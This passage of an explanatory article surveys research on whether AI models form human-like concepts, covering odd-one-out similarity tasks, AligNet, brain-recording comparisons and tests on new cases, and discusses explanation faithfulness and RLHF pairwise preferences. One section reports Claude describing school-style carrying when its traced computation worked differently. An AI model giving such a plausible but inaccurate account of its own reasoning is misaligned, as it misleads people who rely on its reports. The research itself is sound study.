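# Do AI models share human concepts, and do explanations of their reasoning help people judge their answers?

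## What it means for a model to have a concept and for a person to understand it

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples. Training adjusts numbers inside the program, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the data, and nobody chooses its internal categories in advance. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks that learn from text. They answer questions about birds, tax law and chest pain, so they must sort things into categories somehow, and researchers ask whether they sort them as people do. Researchers also ask whether a model's internal categories and reasoning can be put into a form people can read, and whether reading it helps people pick the better of two answers.

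Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study parts of this subject, often without using one another's results. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) lists six names these fields have used for one idea. The paper settles on "representational alignment", which is roughly the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a model, treat the same things as similar or different.

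### Activations, layers and directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the list in a transformer as a shared channel that each layer takes as input and adds its results to, so the activation at a late layer is the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far.

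Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show how researchers use them. Suppose a network produces the following lists at some layer (the numbers are invented).

| Word | Activation | Score along (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow | (3, 4, 1) | 5 |
| hammer | (4, −3, 2) | 0 |
| kettle | (−8, 6, 1) | 0 |

Each activation is a point in a space with three axes, and (0.6, 0.8, 0) is a direction in that space. A point's score measures how far it lies along the direction, and is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sparrow scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. If other birds also score high and other objects score near zero, the direction is a candidate for the network's representation of birds, meaning the pattern of activations that stands for them. No single entry is enough to pick out the sparrow, since the hammer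 has higher first and third entries and the kettle has a higher second entry. Researchers can also edit an activation. Adding five times the direction to the hammer gives (7, 1, 2), which scores 5. If the network then continues as if the text had mentioned a bird, the direction causally affects what the network does.

Researchers turned to directions because single neurons are hard to interpret. Barez and colleagues report that one neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that a person would see as unrelated. One activation can also lie along many directions. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the activation for the Matterhorn might lie along directions such as tallness, symmetry, pyramid and peak.

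The best-known evidence that concepts are directions comes from lists of numbers that stand for single words. In 2013, researchers found that the list for "king" minus the list for "queen" roughly equals the list for "man" minus the list for "woman", as if one direction led from male to female (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*). Such regularities don't always hold. GloVe, a well-known set of these lists, scored 75% on one collection of analogy questions but below 30% on a larger one. Some concepts also take other shapes, such as the days of the week, which language models place on a circle. Barez and colleagues therefore treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

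### What counts as having a concept

People use concepts to classify things and to draw conclusions about them. If we classify an animal as a bird, for example, we can infer that it can probably fly. Psychologists have long tried to find out what information people use to do this. According to the entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they began with definitions, such as "unmarried man" for a bachelor. Eleanor Rosch proposed instead that people use prototypes, which are sets of properties that members of a category typically have. This would explain why people accept that a penguin is a bird but are slower and less accurate at classifying such atypical cases. Others suggested that people store a few examples, such as a metal spoon and a wooden one. Developmental psychologists then found that children reason from theories about what makes a thing what it is. Children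 say that an animal that was born a skunk is still a skunk even if it comes to look and behave like a cat. A system that classified animals only by appearance might sort ordinary skunks and cats perfectly but misclassify this animal. Psychologists now largely accept that prototypes, examples and theories all play a part in human concepts.

Many philosophers take a concept to be a mental representation. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes, take it to be an ability. On their view, having the concept CAT might mean being able to tell cats from non-cats and draw certain inferences about them. The ability view suits experiments because a researcher can test how a child, an animal or a network sorts things without first settling what mental representations it has. For that purpose, a concept is a category or property that lets its holder sort cases,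 including new ones, and draw inferences about them.

The main test of whether a model has a concept is whether it can apply it to new cases. A program that has stored a thousand labelled photographs of birds can sort those photographs perfectly by looking them up, so only photographs of unfamiliar birds can show whether it has learned anything about birds. Kim (2023), in *Alignment and Interpretability*, a talk about teaching grandmasters chess concepts from a self-taught program, compares the test to a maths lesson in which the teacher sets a problem the student has never seen. Reciting a definition is weaker evidence. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), seven language models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to classify, generate or edit examples of the concepts they had just defined.

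Researchers who look inside networks tend to use the word "concept" more loosely. Barez and colleagues use it to mean a distinct, reusable unit of information, which may have no name in any human language. *From Found to Designed* (2026) sets a higher standard for human concepts, which it says form hierarchies, combine with one another and stay stable from person to person. It argues that the structure researchers have recovered from language models falls far short of this standard. A direction in a network's activations that responds to birds is therefore evidence that the network may have the concept of a bird, but whether it does depends on how it handles birds it has not encountered before.

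### Legible and faithful explanations

An explanation is legible if a person can read and follow it, and faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a legible but unfaithful explanation. The researchers traced how the model Claude adds 36 and 59 and found parallel paths, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. A printout of the activations would be faithful, since every number in it belongs to the process, but illegible, since nobody could follow it.

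Reading an explanation carefully cannot settle whether it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) point out that a reader able to judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Readers instead judge how convincing the explanation is, so checking its faithfulness requires testing the model itself. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that it used features (directions that often match something a person can name) for Texas in an intermediate step. When they swapped these for features of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

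Every explanation simplifies, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a written line of reasoning faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, whether or not its steps are valid.

Legibility and faithfulness sometimes rise together. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training for faithfulness alone raised a model's legibility scores by 1.5 points on average, while training for correct answers alone lowered them by 2.1. Another language model gave those scores, so they are only indirect evidence of legibility to human readers.

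### Acceptance and discrimination

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's utility, which is whether it helps people reach their goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility. When the goal is to judge a model's answers, the relevant measure is discrimination, which is how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, apart from how willing they are to accept answers in general. It is easy to measure acceptance instead, which is how often people judge the answers correct, whether or not they are.

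Suppose a reader sees 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and accepts 30 of the correct ones and 20 of the incorrect ones. With explanations attached, the reader accepts 40 of the correct ones and 30 of the incorrect ones. Acceptance has risen from 50% to 70%, but the reader is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and still judges 60 of the 100 correctly. An experiment that showed only correct answers would have recorded the ten additional correct answers accepted, but not the ten additional errors.

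### Why choices between two answers matter

People's judgements of answers also shape the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater picks the better of two answers to a prompt, a choice called a pairwise comparison. A separate network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this training, which usually includes a penalty for departing too far from the model's earlier behaviour.

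The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. In the notation of *Users as Annotators* (2025), with r for an answer's score, it reads:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that only the difference matters. Adding ten points to every score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons can show that A beats B without showing that either is good.

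In training, developers use the formula in reverse, starting from raters' choices and finding the scores that make those choices most likely. Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, and 73% pick the confident one. The best-fitting scores put the wrong answer one point ahead, and the language model learns to write more like it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of this bias, noting that raters may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. More data does not remove the bias because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the reward model approximates human preferences without access to the true reward. Random carelessness does less harm. If raters who would pick the right answer 88% of the time chose at random on half the pairs, the rate would fall to 69%, and the right answer would still lead, though by 0.8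 points instead of 2.

The formula also assumes that every choice reflects a single scale of quality. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways this assumption can fail. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different qualities decide each comparison, and different raters may want different things. However, a pairwise comparison has one clear advantage as a test of readers. A general tendency to believe the model doesn't help them, because only one of the two answers can win.

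### Why the three questions need separate answers

A model may have a human concept that a researcher's tool fails to find. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a network trained on records of Othello, a board game with black and white discs. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that look for a direction separating two groups of activations. Probes for black against white were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. Someone who ran only the first test could have concluded that the network had no clear record of the board. The opposite error is also possible. Barez and colleagues caution that a probe can find information in the activations that the network doesn't use.

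A tool may also give a readable account that is false. Saliency maps are meant to mark the parts of a picture that drove a network's decision. Kim recalls that in 2018 researchers scrambled the weights of a trained image network, which made its predictions random, and got maps virtually indistinguishable from the originals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a similar problem for a newer tool, a pair of models that turns an activation into an English description and then rebuilds the activation from the description. They argue that a successful rebuild shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about what the activation does.

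A faithful account of a model's reasoning may not help its reader. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula with all its weights, a faithful account of how it worked, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a formula with just two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict, but they did not follow it more closely when doing so would have improved their estimates. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights were less likely to correct the formula when it badly overpriced apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. That gap nearly disappeared in a later experiment when a note pointed out the unusual apartments, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted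 people from them.

An explanation can help people judge a model's answers without truthfully describing how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system worked.

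Different studies therefore address different questions. To test whether models form human concepts, researchers compare people's and models' similarity judgements, for instance in an odd-one-out task, where a person or model picks the item of three that belongs least. They also compare network activations with brain recordings. These methods measure representational alignment, but Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that closer alignment does not always make a model behave more like people, so researchers also need to test behaviour on new cases. To study whether anyone can read a model's concepts and reasoning, researchers use tools such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, and reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its final answer. They need to check both against the model's behaviour to show that they are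 faithful. Testing whether any of this helps a person choose which answers to accept requires experiments with human readers. The experimenters must know the right answers and include enough wrong ones to tell whether readers can distinguish between them or just accept what they are shown.

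## Similarity judgements and brain recordings: do models organise things as people do?

When people judge which things belong together, they show how they organise them. Someone who groups a lizard with a goat is probably thinking of animals, while someone who groups it with a leaf may be thinking of colour. Researchers can test a neural network similarly, by checking which pictures or words produce similar activations. They can also compare the arrangement of these activations with brain recordings.

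### The odd-one-out task

When a person picks the odd one out of three items, the choice identifies the pair they find most alike. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* that this avoids a problem with numerical ratings, which are comparable only if everyone uses the scale the same way. Most of the research uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of everyday object. Researchers first gathered 1.46 million choices about these objects from 5,301 online workers, and the number of choices has since grown to about 4.7 million.

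To score a network, researchers feed it the three pictures and calculate how similar each pair of activations is. One way is to multiply the two activations number by number and add the results, as when scoring an activation along a direction. The picture left out of the most similar pair is the network's odd one out. The network's score is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the human one. With three pictures to choose from, random guessing would score 33%.

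A formula called the softmax turns the three similarities into probabilities. With S for the similarity of a pair, it reads:

P(i and j belong together) = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk))

Suppose the similarities are 2.0 for dog and cat, 0.5 for dog and truck, and 0.3 for cat and truck. The exponentials are 7.39, 1.65 and 1.35, which add up to 10.39. The truck is the odd one out with probability 7.39 / 10.39, or about 0.71. The probability is 0.16 for the cat and 0.13 for the dog.

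Probabilities are useful here because people often disagree. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone would pick the candelabra as the odd one out, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. To measure the disagreement, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and calculated that the best possible predictor would match individual choices only about 67% of the time. A network that scores 50% is therefore about halfway between guessing (33%) and the maximum.

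A network can score badly even though its activations contain the information people use. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Suppose each activation has just two entries, one for the background and one for furriness (the numbers are invented).

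| Picture | Original activation | Reweighted activation |
|---|---|---|
| fox | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| starfish | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |

In the original activations, the fox has a similarity of 9 with the starfish and 1 with the cat, so the cat is the odd one out. Dividing the first entry by three and multiplying the second by three reverses the two similarities, and the starfish becomes the odd one out. The network already represented furriness but gave it too little weight.

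Researchers can learn this kind of reweighting, called a linear map, from human choices. They multiply every activation by the same matrix, which they adjust to maximise the probability the softmax gives to the human choices, with a penalty for large entries. In the 2022 study by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a map learned from THINGS raised agreement on pictures of objects it had not been fitted to. It also helped on two other collections, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. The map had therefore captured something general about human judgements. However, the resulting score measures the network and the map together, and the map was learned from people.

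A high score is also weak evidence that a method will work on new cases. The same study describes VICE, a statistical method that gives each picture a short list of numbers fitted to explain people's choices. VICE scores about 64%, close to the maximum of 67%, but it doesn't process images, so it can't make predictions about a picture that was missing from its training triplets.

### Which networks choose as people do

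In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well networks recognise objects and how closely their odd-one-out choices match people's. The correlation between networks' odd-one-out scores and their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was only 0.099. Networks with different architectures but the same training objective had similar odd-one-out scores, even when their ImageNet accuracies differed widely, whereas changing the objective within one architecture changed the scores a lot. Size made little consistent difference, but networks trained on pictures with captions, or on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet, agreed with people substantially more. The networks represented food and animals well, but did poorly when the choice depended on something like sport or royalty.

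Later work has complicated this result. Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, summarise the research since then as showing that large architectures and varied training data both typically help. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, instead looked for what networks have in common. The study broke down the similarity structure of 162 vision models into a small number of dimensions, properties that each picture has to some degree, and counted how often each dimension reappeared across models. The widely shared dimensions were easier to interpret and depended more on what a picture showed. Models with more of them agreed better with human judgements, but differences in architecture, objective, training data, size and performance did not explain why the shared dimensions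 emerged.

In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave 77 language models a text variant of the test, in which the model reads the name of one object and chooses which of two others is more similar to it. They used 128 objects from THINGS and collected 35,000 answers per model. They used each model's answers to map the objects, then rotated and rescaled the map to fit the human one as closely as possible. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models that were not. The total number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and training on images as well as text had limited influence, but the width of some of the models' internal layers predicted agreement with people.

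The advantage of instruction tuning is hard to interpret because Studdiford and colleagues measured written answers rather than activations. They did so because no general method exists for finding where a language model stores its knowledge of objects. A model that follows instructions poorly may give erratic answers even if it represents the objects well. Items from the same category clustered more tightly after instruction tuning, but the researchers built those clusters from the same written answers.

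How closely a model appears to match people also depends on which part of the model researchers examine. Earlier comparisons mostly used embeddings, which summarise a whole word or sentence as one list of numbers. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* instead identifies the neurons responsible for a particular concept, such as "cat", and compares their activation patterns. With this method, language models matched human similarity data about as well as people match one another, and much better than the models' embeddings did.

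### Training networks on human choices

If a model has the information but gives it the wrong weight, training might correct this. THINGS is too small to train on directly. It has millions of judgements but only a few thousand pictures, and Lampinen and Greff explain that large vision models trained on so few pictures quickly overfit and forget much of what they could do before. AligNet, a method from Google DeepMind and its collaborators that appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, avoids this problem by using a model to imitate human judgements on a much larger scale. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*.

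The researchers froze the weights of a strong vision model and trained a small linear map on its outputs to predict the human choices in THINGS. This teacher model matched people on 61.7% of test triplets. They then ran it on about a million ImageNet pictures and grouped these into clusters of similar pictures. They drew millions of new triplets from the clusters, typically with two related pictures and one less related, and used the teacher to label them.

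The teacher's labels were probabilities rather than single answers. In the earlier example, the teacher might give the truck a probability of 0.71 and the cat a slightly higher probability than the dog. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities, a step called distillation. Because the pictures were varied, the students could be retrained without the overfitting that THINGS alone would have caused.

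To test the students, the researchers collected Levels, a new set of human odd-one-out choices that separates three kinds of judgement. Some triplets contain three broadly different things, some three things from the same category, and some two things from one category and one from another.

| Triplet | Agreement before AligNet | Agreement after AligNet | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
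| Three broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Three things from one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before AligNet, many networks were good at telling categories apart, which is what image classifiers learn to do. They were much worse at relating broadly different things, and the weakest scored 36%, barely better than guessing. One ordinary classifier placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because of similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After AligNet, it placed them near other animals. Some of the students' scores exceed the agreement among people because the researchers compared the students with the majority answer to each triplet, and individual people often differ from it.

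The students' uncertainty also came to match more closely how long people took to answer. The researchers measured uncertainty by how evenly a network's probabilities were spread over the three pictures. For broadly different things, the correlation with people's response times ranged from −0.01 to 0.18 before AligNet and from 0.48 to 0.51 after it. Two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about the same on Levels as the better vision models before AligNet, or slightly higher, but well below the students.

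The retraining also helped the networks classify pictures. When they were given a single labelled example of each category, AligNet improved their accuracy on other pictures in 32 of 40 comparisons. One network's accuracy on pictures of pets rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Relations such as "both are animals" seem to be useful for more than imitating people. But the students learned these relations from a teacher that had learned them from human choices, so their scores can't show that networks arrive at the human arrangement by themselves.

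Demircan and colleagues looked for a cause that doesn't depend on human judgements. They suggest that people's representations are flexible because people constantly have to learn new tasks from a few observations. Someone painting an apple may care about its colour, while someone hungry may care that it is a fruit. To simulate this, they used a sparse autoencoder to find concepts such as "small animals" inside a vision model, and turned each one into a task. They then trained a second network to learn new tasks quickly, which is called meta-learning. It saw short sequences of pictures and had to work out which concept the task was based on.

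The meta-learned representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices better than the original ones for all four vision models tested. They also better predicted how people learn a hidden rule, such as whether an object belongs in a kitchen. Another network that trained on the same tasks, but never had to infer which task it faced, did worse in most comparisons, so exposure to the tasks wasn't enough. The new representations were only a linear reweighting of the old ones, which again suggests the original networks held much of the relevant information. Human descriptions had already shaped the concepts in the tasks, though, because the tasks came from a version of CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text.

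### The same choices from different dimensions

Two systems can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Given a dog, a cat and a truck, both might pick the truck, one because the other two are animals and the other because they are furry. A dog, a lizard and a fur coat would distinguish the systems, because the one that groups animals together would pick the coat and the one that groups furry things together would pick the lizard.

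Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, investigated which properties underlie the choices. They used 4.7 million human choices and generated 20 million from VGG-16, an older image classifier that neuroscientists often use as a model of vision. They gave each picture a short list of scores, one per dimension, and adjusted the scores to predict the choices, doing this separately for people and for the network. No score could be negative, and most had to be close to zero, which tends to produce dimensions a person can name, such as "food", "green" or "round". The procedure found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

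The totals were close, but the dimensions differed in content. Two experts rated whether each dimension was mainly about meaning, mainly about appearance or a mixture. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, while many more of the network's were about appearance or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same bias. When Mahner and colleagues altered the colour, shape and background of pictures, the network's scores mostly changed as the names of the dimensions would suggest. But a direct comparison showed substantial differences, with the network's dimensions only approximating the human ones. So a name like "food" can fit a dimension well on many pictures even if the network and people don't use the same category.

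Newer models can come much closer to human judgements, at least in a narrow domain. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had several models that process images and text rate the similarity of 360 photographs of rocks, two at a time. From each model's 64,620 ratings, they built an eight-dimensional map and compared it with one built from human ratings. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the correlation with the human dimension was about 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for red or green hue. With ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80, because GPT-4o's ratings contained information about hue that was spread over more dimensions than the smaller map had.

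Sanders and colleagues then used the maps to predict how people sort 120 rocks into ten categories. They applied a standard theory that people assign a new item to the category whose stored examples it most resembles. Maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted people's answers better than the map from human ratings. This doesn't mean that the models understand people's categories better than people do, because the human map was noisy, with only one or two ratings for most pairs of rocks. Rocks also differ mainly in appearance, whereas Mahner and colleagues found the largest gap between models and people in dimensions that concern meaning.

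### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Most human brain recordings in this research come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of nerve-cell activity, in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A voxel has no natural counterpart among the entries of a model's activation, so researchers need a way to compare brain recordings with activations without pairing voxels and entries by hand.

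One solution is representational similarity analysis. Researchers show a person and a network the same items and make a table for each, recording how different the responses are for every pair of items. They then calculate how well the two tables correlate. With 180 concepts, each table covers 16,110 pairs, so the tables can be compared even if the brain response has 300 voxels and the network's response has 4,000 entries.

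Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works similarly. Researchers subtract the average from each system's responses, build a table of similarities for each, and measure how far the tables overlap. With K and L for the two tables, a common version reads:

CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

The score runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if you double all the numbers from one system. When each system produces only one number per item, the score equals the square of the ordinary correlation. For example, if a network's numbers for dog, cat and truck are 1, 0 and −1 and a brain region's are 1, 1 and −2, the score is 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75.

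Another approach is to predict the brain's responses from the network. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) fitted a weighted sum of a model's activation entries to brain responses on 80% of the items, then tested it on the remaining 20% to guard against memorising. However, the weights are another learned linear map, so the prediction can rely on whatever part of the network resembles the brain and ignore the rest.

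Ryskina and colleagues used brain recordings from 17 people who had seen 180 concepts presented in sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. They looked for brain areas that responded to a concept in the same way in all three forms. Such an area might respond strongly to birds and weakly to art in every form. The 15 models predicted responses better in these areas, even in those that did not react strongly to language. This is some of the more direct evidence that the match between models and brains involves concepts, since a sentence about a bird and a photograph of one have little else in common.

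### What the brain comparisons have found

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far, covering 630 networks. The researchers gave photographs to 594 vision models and their captions to 36 language models, then used CKA to compare each network with fMRI recordings of people looking at the same photographs. Networks that did better on standard benchmarks also tended to be more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

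The figure of 0.89 describes the relationship between language models' benchmark results and their similarity to the brain, not the degree of similarity. The similarity scores themselves were small, staying below about 0.23 for language models and 0.1 for vision models on a scale that goes up to 1. Noise in brain recordings lowers such scores, so a score of 0.1 doesn't mean that 90% of what a vision model does is foreign to the brain, but the scores still leave much unexplained. More than a third of the language models belong to one family, Qwen, so the 36 results are not independent.

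Several groups, including Du and colleagues (2025), have tested whether models that learn from pictures as well as text match the brain better than models that learn from text alone. Bavaresco, De Heer Kloots and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing*, found that they do, both when people saw a concept word with a picture and when they saw it in a sentence. But only some of the models, such as LXMERT and IDEFICS2, had this advantage because they had learned more human-like concepts in training. Others were highly sensitive to the picture or sentence supplied during the test. Newer models that generate text also matched the brain less well than older ones designed only to encode pictures and text. Studdiford and colleagues found little benefit from training on images when they measured similarity judgements, so the benefit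 seems to depend on the kind of comparison.

The match with the visual system may owe more to texture than to concepts. A network could predict the brain's response to a photograph of a dog because both respond to the dog, or because both respond to the texture of its fur. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people who viewed ordinary photographs, photographs with the background removed, and scrambled versions that kept the texture but no recognisable object. They then used the activations of five networks to predict the brain's responses. The networks' activations for the scrambled versions predicted responses to the ordinary photographs almost as well as their activations for the ordinary photographs did.

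*Shared texture-like representations, not global form*, a paper from August 2026, makes the broader claim that networks match human vision because both register texture, rather than because both register overall shape. It notes that making a network better at recognising objects does not reliably make it better at predicting brain responses, which is hard to explain if the match comes from shared object recognition. One reason for caution about the 2024 experiment is that the researchers made the scrambled pictures with another image network, so the pictures may have preserved just the kind of information that such networks use. Another is that people saw each picture for only a tenth of a second, which left little time for slower processing.

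Other evidence suggests that meaning plays a larger part in the brain than in networks. *Feature-based principles of category selectivity in human visual cortex and deep neural networks* examined which categories most strongly drive a high-level visual area and the corresponding layers of networks. A small set of mostly semantic dimensions explained the brain area's category preferences, while the networks' preferences required a larger set of mostly visual dimensions. Mahner and colleagues found the same difference in odd-one-out choices.

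### Why good predictions are not enough

According to an influential 2024 hypothesis, networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. Its proponents speculated that the brain's visual representations are converging with them too. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, argues that vision models and brains are not currently converging. Networks explain only about half of the variation in how neurons in high-level visual cortex respond, and this has hardly changed in ten years. According to research he cites, as vision models have passed about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, they have become worse at predicting these neurons' responses. Shen and colleagues found the opposite trend, but they used a different measure and fMRI, which combines the activity of many neurons in each voxel.

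Researchers have also begun to reverse the test. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) distinguishes forward predictivity (how well a network predicts the brain) from reverse predictivity (how well the brain predicts the network). Suppose a network represents an object's shape, its size and a pattern of pixels that no animal notices, while the brain represents only shape and size. The network can predict the brain perfectly, but the brain cannot predict how the network represents the pixel pattern. A study that tested only the forward direction would miss this difference.

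Muzellec and Kar found in 2026 that neural networks predicted the activity of neurons in the brain fairly well, but neurons were much worse at predicting many of the networks' internal responses. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026), says they used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and aeroplanes, and 300 images of the same objects in other styles. Comparisons between one brain and another did not show this asymmetry, so noisy recordings alone are unlikely to explain it. Mineault suggests that networks pick up many fragile properties that brains ignore. In support of this, networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images were easier to predict from the brain.

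This need not contradict the evidence that networks and brains share some dimensions. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions from networks with varied designs and found some that recurred across networks, including ones that reflect meaning. According to Mineault, networks can share a small core of dimensions while each also has many of its own. The dimensions peculiar to one network each account for little of the variation in its activity, so they barely affect the usual similarity measures.

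A single score can also hide differences in the forward direction. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) breaks the brain's response into components and checks which ones a network recovers. It compared 29 pairs of networks, each with one trained network and one with the same architecture but random weights. In 23 pairs, recovery differed by more than 0.035, whereas 90% of comparisons between similarly accurate human brains showed a smaller difference than that. The trained network did better in 21 of the 23. Training therefore usually makes a network more like the brain, in ways that overall accuracy may not reveal.

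A more demanding test is to use a network to control neurons. Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used leading models to create images intended to make neurons fire at chosen levels, then showed them to monkeys. The models had seemed equally good at predicting brain activity, but differed in how well their images controlled it. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

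Most of these studies concern objects or single concepts, but much of what people know is about relations between things. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. *Human brains track who did what to whom in ways AI language models don't* (Dolan, 2026) describes an fMRI study that tested sentences like these. When word order changed the meaning, language models organised the sentences differently from human brains. A model may therefore organise single concepts much as people do but represent the relations between them differently.

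## Tests on new cases: do models extend concepts as people do?

A model may give the same answers as a person on every case so far and a different answer on the next one. To test whether a model extends a concept as people do, researchers need new cases where the human rule and a plausible alternative give different answers.

### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a puzzle shows a column of shapes, and the solver has to work out which two disappear. The table gives the size of each shape from top to bottom (the numbers are invented).

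| Case | Shapes at the start | Left after removing the top and bottom shapes | Left after removing the two smallest shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 2, 5, 6, 3 | 5, 6 | 5, 6 |
| Example 2 | 1, 7, 4, 3 | 7, 4 | 7, 4 |
| New case A | 3, 8, 5, 2 | 8, 5 | 8, 5 |
| New case B | 6, 2, 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 6, 5 |

Both rules fit both examples and give the same answer on new case A, so a solver can get A right without using the rule the designer had in mind. Only new case B shows which rule the solver learned. Removing the smallest shapes is also consistent with the examples, so a designer who accepts only "2, 3" is testing whether the solver generalises as people do, as well as whether it can reason.

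This is a simplified version of a puzzle that Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave to people and three models in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. One person wrote that the top and bottom objects should be removed, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same rule. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removed the first two. Its rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

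### Texture and shape in image classifiers

Photographs are ambiguous in the same way. A cat's outline and its fur nearly always appear together, so a network can learn to recognise cats by either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos (2018) separated the two by giving a photograph of a cat the texture of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, labelled the original photograph a tabby cat and the altered one an Indian elephant.

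Researchers summarise many such pictures with a shape-bias score, which *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) writes as:

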